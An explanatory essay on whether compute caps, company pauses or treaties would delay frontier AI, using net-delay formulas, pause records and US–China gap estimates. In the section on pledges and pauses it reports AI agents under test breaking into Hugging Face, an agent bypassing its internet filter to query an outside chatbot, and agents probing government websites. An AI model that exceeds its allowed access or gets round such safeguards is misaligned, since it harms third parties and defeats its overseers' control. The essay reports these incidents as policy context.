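# Would a compute cap or pause treaty delay AI by more than months?

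## The argument and the measures it concerns

Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some heads of AI companies have proposed slowing or halting work on frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. That year, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that called on AI companies to pause for six months. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed another open letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. A common objection is that such measures would gain very little time, because someone outside the restriction would soon reach the same capability or the companies inside it would catch up once it ended. How much time a measure would gain depends on what it restricts, whom it binds and how long it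 is enforced.

### Compute and better methods

Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. Inference runs an existing model, either to answer a customer or to help the company's own engineers. Both use compute, the processing power of chips. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

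*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number a cluster of chips can perform each second. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a cap on a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS as an example of a cap on a cluster. A cluster of that size, working at full speed, would reach the training cap in 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. A cluster one-hundredth the size would take less than four months, so a cap on cluster size does not by itself limit what a developer willing to wait can train.

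Compute has driven much of the rise in AI capability. The amount used for the top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other source of that rise is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method halves that need, a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP can build a model that previously required 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

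### What a measure restricts and whom it binds

A pause halts the development of models beyond a stated capability or size. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a simple version in which companies must spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. Pacing slows the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, firmly distinguishes the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to have time to confirm it. AI Futures Project, however, counts a temporary pause as one way of pacing.

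A compute cap is a legal limit on compute, and the term covers three kinds of limit. A cap per training run sets the most FLOP that a developer may use to train one model. It does not limit the number of runs or the compute used for experiments or inference. A cap per organisation limits how much compute one developer may use for a given purpose. AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that each company devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Since these are shares, a company that buys more chips also gets more compute for capabilities work, unless regulators tighten the percentages. A cap on total compute limits the stock of chips or their production, but not how efficiently people use the chips they have. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas of this kind, along with export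 controls.

The same restriction can have very different authority behind it. A company can bind itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Several companies can agree on common limits, though Amodei warns that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A national law binds every developer in the country and can put auditors inside the companies. A treaty binds states, which then have to bind their own companies, but no court or police force can make the states comply.

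Public demands conflate these measures. In August 2026 the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reported on the same page that Senator Bernie Sanders had told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause and that the writer Sebastian Mallaby wanted an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) opens with a parody of the resulting confusion, in which a supporter proposes a mutually enforceable agreement with China and the opponent answers that America cannot pause unilaterally.

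### Net delay

Net delay is how much later a specific capability first appears anywhere in the world because of a measure. Nobody can observe it directly, since it compares the actual date with the date the capability would have appeared without the measure. Any estimate of net delay must be for a specific capability, because one measure can delay two capabilities by different amounts.

A pause can delay AI by much less than its own length, or by more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran several proposals through the AI Futures Project's model. Putting off a single training run by six weeks while research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the run was not holding up progress. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. He also modelled a waiting period, which keeps each new frontier model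 out of AI research for some weeks after its training. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The second delay exceeds the wait because the rule applies again with every new model. These figures are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland made the generous assumption that the rule covers every incremental improvement.

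Net delay is also different from a lasting change in what rivals gain by racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model of the problem, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A year-long halt can leave those incentives unchanged, so that everyone races again from a later start. A measure with a tiny net delay may change them if it leaves behind working inspections or persuades a rival that the other side is willing to hold back. Lifland wants an early pause in AI research partly to show China that the United States is serious. That is a reason to pause even if it gains little time, but it needs separate evidence.

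### The five premises

*Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate that Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten published in October 2023, gives an early and plain version of the argument that a measure would delay advanced AI only briefly. It reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause would stop nothing. Even if the pause did stop something, it would end, and then "we're more or less where we are right now". Later writers have added to the argument, which in full draws on five premises.

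1. *A close follower.* Someone whom the measure does not bind is only months behind the leader. AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months.

2. *Better methods.* Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap easier to get under each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour a cap, concede that new techniques "would soon render any fixed threshold outdated" and want regulators to have the power to revise it quickly. Effort can also move to whatever the text leaves out. A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten recalled interwar Germany, which under the limits on its air force turned to rockets, a technology that the Treaty of Versailles did not explicitly mention.

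3. *Stored progress.* Work continues during a pause and developers cash it in afterwards. Chips improve, data piles up and researchers go on having ideas. The name for unused compute or methods that allow such rapid catch-up is an overhang. Suppose that half the usual progress goes on during a pause of twelve months, and that companies can use all of it on the day the pause ends. The net delay is then about six months.

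4. *Hidden violations.* Parties break the rules and nobody notices. Muhammad Amir, writing in Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, contrasts a nuclear programme, with its rare materials and visible plants, with AI, whose data, algorithms, chips and talent lie scattered across the world economy. The difficulty begins at the level of one firm. Of Anthropic's delay, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that no outsider ever saw the original start date.

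5. *Weak penalties and open exits.* Violations come to light but go unpunished, or a party simply leaves. It need not have caught anyone cheating: a freeze, in Amir's account, fails as soon as one side suspects the other. Money pulls the same way, with roughly 40% of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI, by Axios' count.

Many arguments collapse when one premise turns out to be false. This one does not, because its premises describe separate routes to the same capability, and the first route to arrive settles the date. Write T₀ for the date at which the capability would appear without the measure, and T₁ to T₅ for the dates at which it would appear by way of an unbound follower, a developer working under the cap, a company resuming after a pause, a secret violator and a party that defects openly. Then

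net delay = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅) − T₀.

If a treaty closed four of these routes for twenty years but a secret project could still finish two years late, the net delay would be two years. The routes can also combine, since a violator with better methods needs fewer chips, and fewer chips are easier to hide.

A premise of the argument can be true and still not support a delay of only months, because the process it describes may be too slow. Astral Codex Ten accepts that better methods and chips would eventually defeat even a ban on every computer larger than a laptop, but considers it conceivable that such a ban would delay AI by a few decades. A follower would also slow down if the leader stopped, because it would have less to copy. Part of a follower's speed comes from diffusion, its gains from the leader's work, and in particular from distillation, the training of a model on the outputs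 of a stronger one. AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, longer than the size of the US lead alone suggests.

Which routes stay open differs from one kind of measure to the next.

| Measure | Close follower | Better methods | Stored progress | Hidden violations | Penalties and exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's promise | Every other developer, at home and abroad | Only if the promise is a limit on compute | Yes, if research goes on | Outsiders depend on the company's word | No penalty; the company can resume at will |
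| Agreement among companies | Companies that did not sign | Only if the limit is on compute | Yes, if research goes on | Signatories need evaluators inside each firm | Weak without government backing |
| National law | Foreign developers | Yes, if the cap is a fixed number | Yes, if research goes on | Auditors and whistleblowers can check | Courts can punish; lawmakers can repeal |
| Treaty | States that stay outside | Yes, if the cap is a fixed number | Yes, and more with every year | States can hide chips and whole projects | No authority above the parties; any can leave |

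A company's promise is weakest in the first column, because its nearest rival may be in the same city. A treaty that includes both the United States and China covers the nearest follower, so the case against it has to rest on the other four premises. Stored progress then matters more. AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement leaves "dry tinder", large amounts of compute that could drive a very fast advance if the agreement broke down.

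### Who uses the argument, and for what

Some people use these premises to argue against any pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that progress in countries outside a pause sets a deadline for ending it, and that enforcement gets harder as training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller. Amir concludes that governments should give up on a freeze and pursue limits that serve each state whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force. He does not estimate the delay. Matthew Barnett opposed most forms of pause in the 2023 debate for nearly the opposite reason, that a pause might be hard to end.

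In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he wants a legal speed limit, and he wrote in his earlier essay that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the point about authoritarian states as an objection to a one-sided pause, and asks Amodei whether he would support one that included every relevant party.

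Others accept much of the argument and conclude that the measures should be stronger. AI Futures Project says a slowdown in the United States alone would gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he wants a deal with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he is nearly speechless, and he wants development to stop. The employees' letter of July 2026 also asks, according to Fortune (2026), for a slowdown that others can verify and that holds every company to the same rules at the same time.

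The remaining group disputes the numbers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead, so the estimate weakens both the case against slowing down and the case for needing a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, converts a tenfold American advantage in compute into a lead of one to two years. That figure reflects a gap in resources, while ChinaTalk's estimates the gap between the models themselves, which can be much smaller if followers copy well.

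The longest estimates are for restrictions that apply to everyone. Scott Alexander tested severe limits on the whole world's computing resources in a forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI in 2040. The latest arrival date he could produce was 2070. The tool's dates are three years old and 2040 now looks late, but a delay of up to 30 years is still far more than months. David Manheim, who had supported a moratorium in the same debate, came away mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. These writers' estimates in months all concern action by a single company or country. Those who give a number for an agreement that binds everyone who matters estimate years or decades, provided the agreement holds.

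## When one company, or a group of companies, slows down

The premise that a competitor follows closely behind is easiest to test on companies, because the leading American ones are so close in capability. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that they are "rarely more than a few months apart". If one of them stops, another should reach the same capability a few months later, and a simple model gives the resulting delay.

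### The gap to the first company outside

Suppose that the leading company would reach some capability at date T₀ and its nearest rival g months later. The leader pauses and loses d months, while the rival carries on at its old speed. The leader now arrives at T₀ + d and the rival at T₀ + g. The capability exists as soon as either of them has it, so

net delay = min(d, g).

If the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six weeks, the net delay is six weeks, and the leader still arrives first, but with half its lead. If it pauses for six months, the net delay is only three months, because the rival gets there while the leader is still waiting. The second half of the pause delays nothing and leaves the leader three months behind. Repeated pauses draw on the same lead, so two six-week pauses use up nearly all of it, and a third gains almost nothing unless the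 company has pulled ahead again.

If the leader and the second company, which is three months behind, both pause for six months, the leader arrives after six months and the second company after nine. A third company that is five months behind the leader and does not pause arrives after five months, so the net delay is five months. If the third, fourth and fifth companies had joined the leader instead and the second had stayed out, the net delay would be three months. The number of participants matters much less than the gap between the leader and the closest company that does not take part.

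| Who pauses | Gap to the first non-participant | Net delay from a six-week pause | Net delay from a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| The leader and every company except the second | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| The two leading companies | 5 months | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| Every American company | 6 to 7 months | 6 weeks | 6 months |

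The gaps of three and five months are illustrative, while the last row uses ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind Chinese developers are. The true gap to the third American company may be wider than five months. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and expects the others to struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between those two would achieve most of what an agreement among all American companies could.

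The formula assumes that the leader makes no progress during its pause. If its research continues, d is the time it loses, which may be much less than the length of the pause. The formula also assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. The rival might speed up by winning the leader's customers and staff, or slow down if it had been copying or racing the leader. Outsiders do not know g very well, because companies keep strong models unreleased. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later remark that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that overestimates its lead will keep pausing after the pause has stopped delaying anything.

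A company that pauses for longer than its lead also lets a rival overtake it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds the technology itself and 60% if a rival does. He concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet for that company. To make up for the change of leader, three more months would have to raise the chance of a good outcome under the rival by 20 percentage points. The conclusion also depends on the company's belief that it would handle AI better than its rivals, who may believe the same about themselves.

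Häggström rejects this kind of reasoning. He thinks a company that is on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He supports a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), which Scott Alexander has argued against and Vitalik Buterin has defended. A company that stopped for good would gain at most g months directly, so most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness among the public and governments.

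### Pledges and pauses since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter proposed a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted all the key developers to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company paused. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

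Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company writes for itself, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with min(d, g), since a pause gains least when the gap is small. But it also removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

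In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival was sure to refuse. One person quoted in Scientific American at the time made the same point without mentioning China: "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk, who runs xAI, had backed a slowdown in 2023. When Amodei called for one again in September 2026, Musk wrote that he was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), but this did not commit xAI to slowing down.

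OpenAI paused some of its training after an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later.

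A second halt followed in September. An agent in a training run had bypassed its internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

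These pauses show that a leading company can stop at short notice when its own systems alarm it, but they did not stop progress at the frontier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident with the chatbot. By December OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT 6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. Nobody knows when either company would have released these models otherwise, so we can't calculate the net delay from these episodes. But they are consistent with the view that a pause of a few weeks reduces a leading company's lead and changes little else.

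### Anthropic's delay and the waiting periods

In two essays, Amodei tried to turn such emergency stops into a policy. In the first, on 12 September 2026, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of newer AI, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a stronger swarm with the same faults might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone.

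In the second essay, on 30 November, he announced a delay and a waiting period that Anthropic would adopt on its own, and he asked for a law requiring a longer waiting period.

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but put this off until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numerical settings that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

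According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and development during the delay. It has also moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It may be substantial commercially, because a company that finishes its next model six weeks late may lose six weeks of selling the best model on the market. But the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because research did not stop. For the same reason, the transfer of staff may slow Anthropic's progress more than the postponed training run does.

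After Anthropic trains a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, its researchers must wait 14 days before using it to develop stronger successors. Employees may still use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants to keep companies away from what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first small step. His proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

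Häggström roughly estimated the delay from a 14-day wait for each new generation of models. If AI reaches the point at which nobody can stop it after six more generations, and no progress happens during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and got a smaller effect. They found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is so small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

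These figures help explain why Anthropic adopted the short wait and left the long one to Congress. Suppose they show how much time a waiting company loses, and that its nearest rival is three months, or about 91 days, behind. A company that waited 14 days after each model would lose 37 days in all and still be ahead, so the net delay would be 37 days. If it waited 60 days each time and no other company did, it would lose 126 days and its rival would overtake it, so the net delay would be 91 days. If every company within 126 days of the leader also had to wait, the leader would keep its place and the net delay would be the full 126 days. Gould and Bostock point out that even this is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his first essay.

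### Checking a company's word

All of this assumes that the company does what it says. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders will not see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of their training. In that case there would be no delay, and d would be zero.

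There is some evidence against this suspicion. In a document it had to file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. Another commenter on the post argued that a whistleblower might come forward if the company were lying. But neither the filing nor the absence of a whistleblower shows how much the delay slowed Anthropic's research.

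The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Much research could count as either safety or capability work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as which, and Tech Trenches notes that the company has not promised to keep or publish a log of which projects used the new model.

Critics also doubt that Anthropic gave up much. It released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the essay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic little, because the stock was joining widely followed indexes the same day and index funds had to buy it.

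Amodei's main answer to the problem of trust is embedded evaluators, an outside team working inside the company with roughly the access of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic planned to give its evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Such a team could see when a training run starts and who uses a new model. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his explanation of why the company's own reports are not enough: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

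The first results are mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders could not have learned this without access. But Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public got "the verdict without the evidence" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). thezvi adds that the companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

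The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Evaluators the company chooses can still catch violations, but rivals deciding whether to hold back may want someone else to choose the evaluators.

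### Setting an example

A pause that gains only weeks could still be worthwhile if other companies copied it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He reports similar effects among customers and in the media. In the model, each company that follows the example moves the first non-participant further back.

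The embedded evaluators are the best evidence for this effect. On the day of Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that the company would do the same. OpenAI has since let in "at least some form" of them, as thezvi puts it. It is less clear that the effect extends to delays. On the day of the second essay, OpenAI published a statement that people must remain in control of AI, but, as Tech Trenches points out, it included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Rivals' adoption of evaluators is weak evidence that they would copy a pause, because a company that pauses gives up part of its lead, not just some convenience and secrecy.

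Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A long pause would slow the field a little, but Anthropic would lose the lead that makes its example more influential.

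### Why companies cannot simply agree

With an agreement, a company would not have to slow down first and wait for others to follow. But such an agreement between American competitors may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to limit output much like price-fixing. If two AI companies promised each other not to train a better model before a certain date, a court might well treat that promise the same way.

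Companies that agree to slow down for safety reasons could still break antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Companies have a stronger case when they agree on how to test models, because they remain free to compete on everything else. They may also copy one another's conduct, as long as they do not agree to do so. It is therefore legally safer for a company to pause first and let others follow than to make a deal with them, but a company that copies a pause can drop it at any time.

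This is why Amodei's second step needs the government. He suggests that it could issue waivers letting companies coordinate on safety without violating antitrust law, the Associated Press reports. The American Conservative says the plan has the makings of a cartel, because Anthropic and other established companies can afford to comply with heavy rules that newcomers may not survive. Rules that cover newcomers do protect the companies already in front, but if newcomers are exempt, one of them may become the follower that ends the delay.

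The government brought the companies together, but their agreement does not limit how fast they train new models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Amodei says the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

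Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. In the second essay he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In the first he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. Under his proposal, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, accept government-approved testers and embedded evaluators, and observe the waiting period. The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Such a law would also avoid the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

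Whether Congress will legislate is uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the chances to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. Their bill would ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

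Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than its chief executive's essays. A draft bill it had circulated in Congress leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. This emergency power would do little to slow ordinary progress. The waiting period would do more, but it has no bill text or sponsor yet. If Congress imposed it on every American company near the frontier, the first developer outside the rule would probably be Chinese.

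## When one country slows down and its rival does not

If only American companies had to slow down, the min(d, g) rule would limit the net delay to China's gap behind the US, about seven months. But the rule assumes that the follower keeps its old speed, and Chinese developers would also slow down if they had less American work to copy.

### How far behind China is

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the other kind requires a forecast. To judge a halt, however, a government needs the forecast.

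The figure of seven months comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It combines many test results into a single capability score for each model. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and found the last date when the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

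Epoch's data for this estimate end in December 2025. Some later measurements suggest a narrower gap and others a wider one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough substitute for a newer Chinese figure. In July, NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting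 chips abroad and American companies have made distillation harder.

All these figures depend on release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's average gap because American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies do. The measured gap also jumps whenever either side releases a model.

### How much China gains by copying

ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be about 13 months behind without distillation comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute converted this advantage into a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the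 one Epoch measured.

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so the lead time from a compute advantage depends on how many doublings it contains. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. At that rate, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead. This is why ChinaTalk argues that the United States could restrict its companies' compute and still stay ahead.

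The 13-month figure comes from extending a past trend and assuming that Chinese developers turn compute into capability about as efficiently as American ones. If they were more efficient, their own work would explain more of their progress. ChinaTalk doubts that they are more efficient, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more of the new methods.

The estimate for distillation is less certain, because the institute had little evidence to calibrate it. DeepSeek's experiments are among the best evidence available. In one, the company trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that distillation can pass on a skill cheaply, but not how many months a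 developer near the frontier gains. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft separately estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which roughly agrees with the institute's estimate.

Others suspect that distillation matters less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines Anthropic's account of what three Chinese developers did with its models and calls the impact "very mixed". Much distillation uses a model only to clean and refine existing data, which many other models could also do. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions.

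Distillation is also only one form of diffusion. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A follower can adopt methods the leader has already proven, hire or spy on people who know them, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later. Epoch AI recounts that a small team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information. Blocking distillation would not stop this copying, but if frontier development halted, followers would eventually run out of new advances to copy.

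Epoch's average lag, plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models and the six and a half months for distillation, puts China more than 15 months behind without copying. These estimates matter for net delay because copying cannot take a follower beyond the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to surpass the leader.

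If the United States stopped for good, Chinese developers would soon learn what they could from existing American models. After that, they would have to reach each new capability on their own, which the institute's estimate suggests would happen about 13 months later than the Americans would have reached it. They might get there somewhat sooner, since what they had already copied would still help them. The maximum delay from an American halt is therefore closer to 13 months than to seven.

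### An equation for the follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the follower's progress with an equation. In simplified form it is

follower's speed = a + δ × (F − F_B).

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The number δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion. When the leader halts, F stays fixed while F_B rises, so the gap shrinks and the follower gains less and less from diffusion, until it advances only through its own research.

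For example, suppose the follower is six months, or 30 units of capability, behind the leader, and both advance by five units a month until the leader halts. Before the halt, one of the follower's five units comes from its own research and four come from diffusion, so δ is 4/30, or about 13%.

| Months after the halt | Gap left (units) | Speed from diffusion | Speed from own research | Total speed |
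|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

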